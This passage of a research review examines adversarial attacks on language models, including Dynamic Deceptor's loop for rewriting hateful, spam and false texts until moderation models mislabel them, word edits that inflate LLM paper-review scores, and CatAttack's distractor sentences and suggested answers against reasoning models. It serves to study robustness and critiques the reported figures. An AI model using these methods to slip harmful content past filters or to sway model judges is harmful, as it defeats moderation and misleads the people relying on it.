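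Xu and colleagues published only combined rates for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, so its results can't be compared by level. Without examples, PromptAttack succeeded on 50.8% of texts for the version with 7 billion parameters and 63.2% for the one with 13 billion. Examples lowered the smaller model's rate to 40.1% because it copied their layout, writing the old and new sentences with an arrow between them, and the filter rejected many of these texts. Attacks written by GPT-3.5 fooled the two Llama models more often than their own did, at 65% and 74%, so a better writer evidently helps even when it isn't the model under attack.

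### Rewriting until the filter gives way

Two years later, the nine instructions had almost no effect on larger models. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, ran PromptAttack against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B with its strongest settings and no filter. The attack succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts in each of five tasks. They attribute this to the newer models' robustness to small edits, but the tasks had also changed, and a typo may change the label of a lukewarm film review far more easily than that of spam, abuse or a blatant falsehood.

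Their own attack, Dynamic Deceptor, gives one language model several jobs:

1. It explains why the attacked model gave the text its label.
2. It turns that explanation into an instruction for rewriting this particular text.
3. It follows the instruction and writes a new version.
4. It scores the new version's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The version needs at least 7 when GPT-4o does the scoring and 6 when Llama does.

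If the attacked model still gives the correct label, or the similarity is too low, the process repeats with feedback for up to eight rounds. A cheaper attack, Static Deceptor, skips the first two jobs and gives the writer only feedback on whether its last attempt worked and was similar enough. With GPT-4o, the first attack costs about 7 cents per text and Static Deceptor about 1.5 cents.

| Texts to disguise | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic | Llama-3-70B, Static |
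|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

An attacker can use one model to write attacks on another. When GPT-4o wrote the attacks on Llama-3-70B, they succeeded on 48% to 93% of texts, depending on the task. The attack texts are also fluent. A perplexity filter set to flag 1% of ordinary texts missed more than 90% of the texts produced by Dynamic Deceptor.

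But many of the rewrites succeeded by removing whatever made the text harmful. One tweet gave a woman a score out of ten and called her an insulting name. GPT-4o wrote itself an instruction to keep the meaning but remove "any hateful or offensive language", and the new tweet rated "this person" instead. The score is still demeaning, but without the insult a human moderator might also let the tweet through. Another text falsely claimed that a congressman was "responsible for" the loan guarantee for Solyndra, a failed solar company. GPT-4o changed this to say that he "supported" the guarantee, which is a weaker claim that a fact-checker would have to check separately.

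Sultana and colleagues acknowledge this after looking through the texts themselves. The abusive ones had become milder, placeholders had often replaced links and phone numbers in spam, and some of the fake news now contained invented scenarios. They didn't have a panel of readers relabel the results, so the 97% success rate on hateful tweets is an upper limit on how often GPT-4o was wrong, and the true rate may be much lower. The spam results are more convincing, because a message can lose its shouting and still lure people into calling a number.

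### Small edits to papers under review

The older word- and character-level attacks still seem to affect large models when the output is a score rather than a label. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1 reviewed machine-learning papers and rated each on eight aspects, from 1 to 10. The researchers assumed that a model had attended to passages of the paper that reappeared in its review. They edited those passages and kept the edits that most raised the total score.

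They also tested whether 31 master's and doctoral students could notice the edits. The students first saw an original paper beside an attacked one and said which was which, or that they couldn't tell. They then learned that a paper had been altered, and by what method, and looked for the altered paragraph. The published percentages leave out the students who couldn't tell. The counts below assume 29 responses per attack, a number that fits those percentages.

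| Attack | Level | Rise in GPT-4o's total | Rise across the four models | Which paper: right / wrong / unsure | Which paragraph: right / wrong / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | Character | 4.4 | 2.6–4.4 | 8 / 5 / 16 | 24 / 1 / 4 |
| PuncAttack (stray punctuation) | Character | 4.1 | 2.5–4.1 | 15 / 2 / 12 | 18 / 8 / 3 |
| TextFooler | Word | 4.7 | 3.0–4.7 | 10 / 6 / 13 | 7 / 20 / 2 |
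| BERT-ATTACK | Word | 4.7 | 2.4–4.7 | 4 / 4 / 21 | 2 / 24 / 3 |
| StyleAdv (biblical style) | Sentence | 4.7 | 2.9–4.7 | 16 / 6 / 7 | 4 / 15 / 10 |

The level of the attack made little difference to the scores. On GPT-4o, the total rose on average by 4.2 points for character edits, 4.7 for word edits and 4.7 for sentence edits, or about half a point per aspect. An attack counted as successful if the total rose by at least one point, which happened for 71% to 92% of papers.

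Some of that rise may be noise. The models ran at a setting that lets scores vary from one reading to the next, and the search kept the best total from roughly 25 to 70 queries. If a paper's total varied with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 50 readings would typically be about 4.5 points above the average even without edits. Stray punctuation raised scores nearly as much as rewriting sentences in the style of the Bible, which is suspicious because the punctuation changed less than 1% of the characters in the edited sentences. The researchers' significance test compares scores before and after the attack, so it can't separate the effect of an edit from the effect of picking the best reading. Scoring the unaltered paper equally often and keeping its best total would separate the two effects.

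Once the students knew what to look for, most found the misspelled or oddly punctuated paragraph, but few found the one with swapped words. BERT-ATTACK was the hardest to spot. Students picked out the attacked paper 50% of the time, but that figure is based on only eight answers.

Nobody asked the students whether the papers still made the same claims. In one example, BERT-ATTACK changed a method for "implicit relation discovery" into one for "explicit relation discovery". A reader could easily miss the swap, but it reverses the meaning of a technical term. BERT-ATTACK's edited sentences nevertheless had an average BERTScore of 0.98.

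### Why cosine similarity can miss an opposite

Most automatic checks of meaning turn each text into a vector and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Suppose an encoder represented each sentence with two numbers, one for topic and one for sentiment. "This movie is so good" might be (3, 0.7) and "This movie is so bad" (3, −0.7). Their cosine is (9 − 0.49) / (9 + 0.49), or about 0.90. It is high despite the opposite sentiments because the shared topic value is much larger than the sentiment values.

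The vectors in this example are invented, but the result matches a real one. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, found that the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, gives these two sentences a cosine of 0.90 and gives "This movie is so tasty" 0.89. They blame the encoders' training, much of which involves predicting missing words or neighbouring sentences. This training leaves sentence vectors with the same fault that counter-fitting corrects in word vectors.

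To fix this, they built an encoder that averages the vectors from seven small classifiers, each trained on human-labelled texts. A classifier that has to tell good reviews from bad ones must represent the two words differently. The new encoder gave the "bad" sentence a cosine similarity of 0.63 and the "tasty" one 0.95.

### Counting only the successes that people accept

To compare encoders, Herel and colleagues defined a "real attack success rate":

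real success rate = attack success rate × share of successes that people accept

Five annotators, all native speakers or certified at the highest level of English, rated up to 100 successful attacks per setting. They scored from 1 to 4 whether the original and altered texts had a similar meaning, and an average of at least 2.5 counted as accepted. The table shows TextFooler's results against RoBERTa models when it used each encoder to check meaning.

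| Texts | Success, Universal Sentence Encoder | Real success | Success, new encoder | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
| Hateful tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| Film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

On Yelp, the ordinary success rates differ by three points, but the real ones differ by a factor of five. Herel and colleagues say that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded, but their Yelp figures imply 92%, since only 7.2 of every 90.5 successes passed. The share to discard may be even higher, because the annotators were told to ignore bad grammar and judged whether the meanings were "similar", the wording that Morris and colleagues warn against.

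The new encoder's advantage probably wouldn't carry over fully to other subjects. Two of its seven classifiers were trained on Yelp and film reviews, so on those texts it partly checks whether the sentiment survives. It improved least on the hateful tweets, where using BERTScore as the check already gave a real success rate of 37.5%.

Strict limits also look worse when attacks are compared by real success rate. With the new encoder, an attack using the strict limits of Morris and colleagues changed RoBERTa's label for 12.6% of film reviews, and people accepted nearly all of the results, for a real rate of 11.8%. The looser attack produced far more texts that people rejected, but also five times as many that they accepted. An attacker who can have a person pick out the acceptable texts would choose the looser attack.

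### GPT-4o and people as judges of the label

Having people rate every attack is slow, so researchers have started to use language models instead. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used both people and language models. LBA is a word-level attack for cases where the attacker sees only the predicted label, not its probability. It swaps in random synonyms until the label changes, then uses the rest of a fixed number of queries to look for a version with fewer and better swaps. It sometimes accepts a worse version, which helps it escape a poor early choice.

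GPT-4o labelled texts that LBA and four other attacks had generated to attack BERT. Ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of 50 attacked texts per method and dataset. The figures show how often the assigned label matched the original.

| Attack | Short film reviews, GPT-4o | Short film reviews, people | Long film reviews, GPT-4o | Long film reviews, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
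| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

The two sets of figures never differ by more than about four points, and both single out HLA's long reviews as much the worst. On short reviews, GPT-4o and people agree that roughly a third of the supposed successes no longer carry the original label. (GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the unaltered short reviews correctly.)

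This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because GPT-4o and the volunteers judged different texts. GPT-4o judged texts from attacks with a smaller query budget. On long reviews, LeapAttack changed 19.9% of the words with that budget and 10.9% with the larger one, so the volunteers had easier texts but still scored two points lower. The averages also don't show whether GPT-4o and the volunteers made mistakes on the same reviews. Guo and colleagues call a GPT-4o-mini model that they attacked "GPT-4o", so the judge may have been GPT-4o-mini too.

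GPT-4o also reported whether it fully understood each text, and these results were much less favourable. It gave 94.7% of LBA's Yelp reviews their original label but marked only 32.4% as fully understood. In one review, LBA changed "top notch" service to "top buttocks", and Llama 2 switched its label to negative, though the rest of the review is clearly positive.

### How far to trust a model's verdict on meaning

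Language models can catch reversals of meaning that embedding-based scores miss. Sultana and colleagues compared a sentence describing a project as "a complete success" with one describing it as "a complete failure". The pair had a cosine similarity of 0.82 and a BERTScore of 0.96, but GPT-4o rated their similarity 1 out of 10, the lowest score.

The most direct measurement of agreement comes from *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a study of attacks that lead models to make false statements. Its targets include GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which are newer than GPT-4o, though both are small models. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite also served as the judge. Two people applied the judge's own criteria to 150 random examples, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

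kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other on whether the attacked text was equivalent to the original. The judge's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, and the two people's kappa was 0.63. If half the texts were equivalent, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.64 to 0.68 would mean the judge and a person gave the same verdict on 82% to 84% of texts.

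Agreement on a random sample doesn't guarantee that a judge will be reliable inside an attack, because the attack keeps trying texts until one passes. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one in ten texts whose meaning has changed. If an attack tries eight such texts independently, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Sultana and colleagues saw something like this with Llama as the judge. On spam, Static Deceptor beat the more elaborate attack, but many of its successful texts were short fragments of the original message, which Llama had still rated as highly similar. The researchers recommend GPT-4o as the judge instead.

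A judge also has to read the attacked text, so the attacker can use that text to influence the judge's rating. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) includes an example in which a minimal change to a text raised a model judge's score from 9.3 to 10.0. If the same model writes the attack, is fooled by it and rates its similarity to the original, one weakness can affect all three steps. Using a different model as the judge reduces that risk, but only human readers can establish what share of the texts it accepts have changed in meaning.

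## Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models: CatAttack

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate working before it answers. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether this working helps a model notice when a sentence is irrelevant to the problem. They added sentences such as "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives" to mathematics problems.

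CatAttack is a black-box, untargeted attack that appends a sentence to a problem without changing the problem's own words. As with universal triggers, an attacker can reuse the same words on any problem, but a language model writes them without using gradients. Unlike AddSent, which relied on repeating the question's words, CatAttack can use an unrelated sentence, such as a remark about sleeping cats.

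### From 2,000 problems to about 55 real errors

The search has five steps:

1. GPT-4o receives a problem, its correct answer and a record of failed attempts, and adds a few words before or after the problem. It then checks its own version for changes to the original wording.
2. DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that doesn't write long working, tries to solve the result.
3. A judge model compares V3's answer with the reference answer. If V3 was right, GPT-4o tries again, up to 20 times.
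4. The problems that defeated V3 go to DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model from the same family.
5. The researchers read the problems that also defeated R1 and solve them themselves.

R1 can write thousands of words of reasoning per problem, so attacking it directly would be slow and expensive. The search therefore targets V3 instead.

GPT-4o's instructions included example attacks, one of which adds "The answer is 4, right?" to an equation whose solution is 3. One of the three triggers the search found, a question suggesting a number, closely resembles this example.

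| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Sampled from several collections | 2,000 |
| V3 solved the unaltered version | 1,618 |
| V3 failed on an edited version | 574 |
| R1 failed on it too | 114 |
| The edited problem kept its meaning (60%) | about 68 |
| R1's answer was really wrong (about 80% of those) | about 55 |

The last two counts follow from Rajeev and colleagues' percentages. These counts reduce the attack's success rate on R1 from 20% of the 574 problems to about 10%.

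GPT-4o was instructed not to change any words in the problem, but 40% of the edited problems that reached the manual check no longer meant the same thing. Some of its additions introduced numbers that affected the answer. As with the transfer filter in Adversarial GLUE, edits that change the meaning easily pass the earlier steps, because the judge marks the right answer to the changed problem as wrong. In the other cases that failed the check, R1's answer matched the researchers' own solution, so either the reference answer or the judge must have been wrong.

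Some of the 574 successful attacks on V3 may be due to chance. V3 had up to 20 chances to fail on each problem, and a 2.2% chance of error each time would alone produce failures on 35% of problems (1 − 0.978²⁰). V3 got 19% of the original 2,000 problems wrong without any attack, so it probably solved many of the others only narrowly. Having V3 answer each unaltered problem 20 times would show how many of the failures the added words caused.

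### What "three times as many errors" means

Rajeev and colleagues picked three sentences from the successful edits that don't depend on the problem. They added each of these triggers to 225 new problems from nine sources and gave the altered problems to R1 and to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The table shows each model's error rate as a multiple of its rate on the unaltered problems. I have assumed that the paper numbers the triggers in the order it introduces them.

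| Added sentence | R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments. | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives. | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Could the answer possibly be around 175? | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

R1 got 1.5% of the unaltered problems wrong, and 4.5% wrong when a failure under any of the three triggers counted as an error. Saying that the error rate tripled gives a very different impression from saying that it rose by three percentage points, though both are correct. R1 still solved more than 95% of the problems under all three triggers. The abstract's "greater than 300%" increase is wrong, because a rate that triples has risen by 200%.

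The threefold figure also depends on how many attempts R1 got at each problem. If the triggers did nothing and R1 had a 1.5% chance of an error on every attempt, it would fail at least once in three attempts on 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of problems, almost exactly the reported rate. Real errors are less evenly spread. If R1 always failed on the same few problems, two extra attempts would add no failures and the rate would stay at 1.5%. The fair baseline lies somewhere between 1.5% and 4.4%. Measuring it would require running R1 on each unaltered problem as many times as on its altered versions, and counting the problem as failed if any answer was wrong.

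The baseline in the paper doesn't seem to work that way. The paper's error rates for the separate sources are all multiples of 0.5% and add up to the distilled model's combined rate of 8.0%. This suggests that they count whole problems out of about 200, with sixteen failures for the distilled model and nine for R1. But the distilled model's baseline is about 2.8%, which isn't a whole number of problems out of 200, so it is probably an average over repeated runs. (The paper gives the number of runs as six in one place and ten in another.) If so, the paper compares a count of problems that failed under any trigger with an average for single attempts.

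The figures for single triggers don't have this problem. On R1, they imply error rates of about 2.6% for the savings advice, 1.5% for the cat fact and 3.0% for the suggested number. The cat fact, which gave the attack its name, therefore had no effect on R1 and raised the distilled model's errors by about a quarter, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

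### A cat fact is irrelevant, but a suggested answer isn't

Rajeev and colleagues describe all three sentences as irrelevant, but only the cat fact has no bearing on any of the problems. In their example, somebody flips a coin 12 times and the first two flips are heads. The chance of at least ten heads in total is then 7/128, but with the cat fact added, the model answered 7/32. The cat fact doesn't change the problem, so this answer is an error.

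The savings advice can seem relevant when the problem is about money. Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and takes ten months to earn the cost back. She must make $2,500 a month after expenses, so her monthly revenue is $4,000. With the advice added, the model answered $4,625. Kim would need this revenue if she saved 20% of her profit each month and repaid the cost with the rest: 0.8 × (4,625 − 1,500) = 2,500. The model seems to have treated the advice as a condition of the problem, and a careful student might do the same.

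The trigger "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" suggests an answer to the problem. It was the strongest trigger on R1, and Rajeev and colleagues call it the most effective across all models, although on the distilled model it did no better than the cat fact. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) uses a similar question, "Should the answer be" followed by a wrong option, as one of eight ways to pressure a model after it has answered. The others include "Are you sure?" and a false claim to expertise. The suggested number is more like these attempts at persuasion than like an irrelevant fact, because a model that changes its answer to match is following a hint from the person asking.

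In at least one case, R1 gave the number suggested by the added question, so an attacker who wanted that answer would have succeeded. The problem asks for the length of one side of a triangle, which is 61. When the question about 175 followed the problem, R1 made a mistake in the geometry, reached a contradiction, wrote that the problem "suggests the answer could be around 175" and answered 175.

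The paper doesn't count how often this happened, so it gives no targeted success rate. In its other example, Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's. The table of examples shows the model's answer for Bob changing from 171.43 to 160, but 160 is correct. Either the two answers are in the wrong order and the hint pulled the model most of the way from 160 to 175, or the hint corrected a mistake. Counting the answers close to 175 with and without the hint would show how far an attacker can steer a model this way. The cat fact and the savings advice don't name an answer, so an attacker can't use them to steer the model toward a particular one.

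Rajeev and colleagues also write that people ignore the triggers when told to solve the problem, but they didn't test this on readers. Their manual check came earlier, on the individually edited problems, and the checkers knew what to look for. The claim is believable for the cat fact, but less so for financial advice in a problem about money or for a suggested number when the solver is unsure. Testing people on both versions of the problems, as Jia and Liang did, would settle the question.

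### Longer answers

Even when a trigger doesn't cause an error, it may cost money by making the answer longer, since companies charge for the text a model generates. Rajeev and colleagues compared the length of each answer with and without a trigger. They also included two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, in this comparison.

| Length with a trigger | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | o1 | o3-mini |
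|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.5 times as long | 42.2% | 28.0% | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| More than twice as long | 32.5% | 16.2% | 9.9% | 6.0% |
| More than four times as long | 15.3% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 3.0% |

In the triangle problem, R1's response grew from 2,346 tokens (words or word pieces) to 16,420.

These figures need a baseline too, because the length of a reasoning model's answers varies even on the same problem. If the length typically varies by a factor of about 1.5 from run to run, and the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve, a second answer to an unaltered problem would be more than 1.5 times as long as the first in 24% of cases, more than twice as long in 11% and more than four times as long in about 1%. Those are nearly the figures for o1, so the triggers may have had little effect on it. Chance is a less likely explanation for the distilled model, whose lengths would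 have to vary by a factor of about 2.6 to produce its figures.

Attackers who want long answers can get them more directly by adding laborious decoy problems to text the model reads. *OverThink* (2025) tests this on nine reasoning models, including GPT-5. Rajeev and colleagues cite an increase of up to 46 times in the text generated by models such as R1 and o1.

### Later tests with distracting text

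Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?* (2025) describes a later version of the CatAttack study, presented at a conference in 2025. That version uses 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and adds models including Llama-3.1, Mistral and Phi-4. Some became up to 700% more likely to give a wrong answer.

That percentage is hard to interpret without the error rates behind it. The published code, Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, measures success as the factor by which the error rate rises, which favours attacks on models that rarely fail. For example, a rise from 0.5% to 4% is a 700% increase, but a model that starts at 20% couldn't show an increase that large even if it failed every problem.

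In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) report accuracy itself. They put much longer distractions around the questions in eleven test sets, including AIME25, a set of hard competition problems. The distractions were random documents, random conversations between a user and a chatbot, or texts that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

| Accuracy on AIME25 | No distraction | Random document | Random conversation | Text resembling the question |
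|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |

Truly irrelevant text lowered the scores of the three larger models by between four and eight points, and that of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by almost 23. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points and the smaller losses are uncertain. DeepSeek's loss of 35 points on similar-looking text is much too large to dismiss. The distractions probably didn't cause this loss by changing the correct answers, because gpt-oss-120b lost only three points on the same texts.

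The abstract's "up to 80%" is the result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model, and it depends on Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean. This average divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so the lowest score affects it heavily. With similar-looking text, the model scored 0.8% on one tool-use test, which is low enough to keep the harmonic mean of all eleven scores below 9% whatever the other ten are. The ordinary average of the same scores falls by 45%.

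Telling models to ignore unrelated statements reduced errors under CatAttack but didn't eliminate them, according to Weights & Biases. When Lee and colleagues tried to protect Qwen3-4B by changing the prompt, its AIME25 score fell by about three points with every kind of distraction. Training the model with rewards for correct answers raised the score by nine to thirteen points. Also rewarding it for picking out the useful information in the prompt made little further difference on AIME25 but helped more on several other tests.

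### Whether more reasoning protects the answer

The best evidence that it does comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering. Its mathematics tests were targeted, with the attacker trying to make the model output 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

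The attacker could write anything between two markers in the prompt. In one attack, this was a long list of example problems answered wrongly in the way the attacker wanted. In another, a language model made up to 25 attempts at writing the text, with feedback on its failures. Longer lists and more attempts worked better, but at any given attack strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the models did more reasoning. With the "times seven" goal, the success rate rose at first, probably because a model needs some reasoning to find the right answer before it can multiply it by seven.

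In these tests, the instructions told OpenAI's models to disregard everything between the markers, so extra reasoning could help simply by making them follow that instruction more reliably. In CatAttack, a model gets no such instruction and has to work out for itself whether the cat fact or the question about 175 belongs to the problem. Zaremba and colleagues found little or no benefit from extra reasoning when the rules were ambiguous, as with requests for information that has both harmful and harmless uses.

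An attacker may also be able to cut a model's reasoning short, which Zaremba and colleagues call a "Think Less" attack. It worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, and it is easy to monitor because the model does unusually little reasoning. CatAttack's triggers tend to lengthen the reasoning instead. In the triangle example, the model wrote seven times as much text and reached the wrong answer.

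Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning can also make open models (DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Phi) more robust, but only if attackers can't see the intermediate steps. When attackers could see them, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This matters most when the reasoning might contain something the attacker wants, such as private information. An attacker who only wants a wrong final answer to a mathematics problem gains less from seeing the steps.

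*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* presents tasks built to show that models do worse when they reason for longer, and Lee and colleagues report that accuracy on distracting text falls as the reasoning gets longer. The second finding doesn't by itself show that length causes errors, because models tend to write more about harder problems, which they are also more likely to get wrong. A better test would give one model the same problem and the same trigger at several fixed levels of reasoning.

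*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation for some of the disagreement. It found that extra reasoning helped most when a model was already fairly robust, and it hypothesizes that the benefit grows as the attacked text becomes more like the model's training data. If so, light training on attacked examples should make later reasoning more effective. For CatAttack, though, such training has so far protected models mainly against the triggers they were trained on. Weights & Biases reports that new triggers still caused errors, and Jia and Liang found the same limit when they retrained BiDAF against AddSent.
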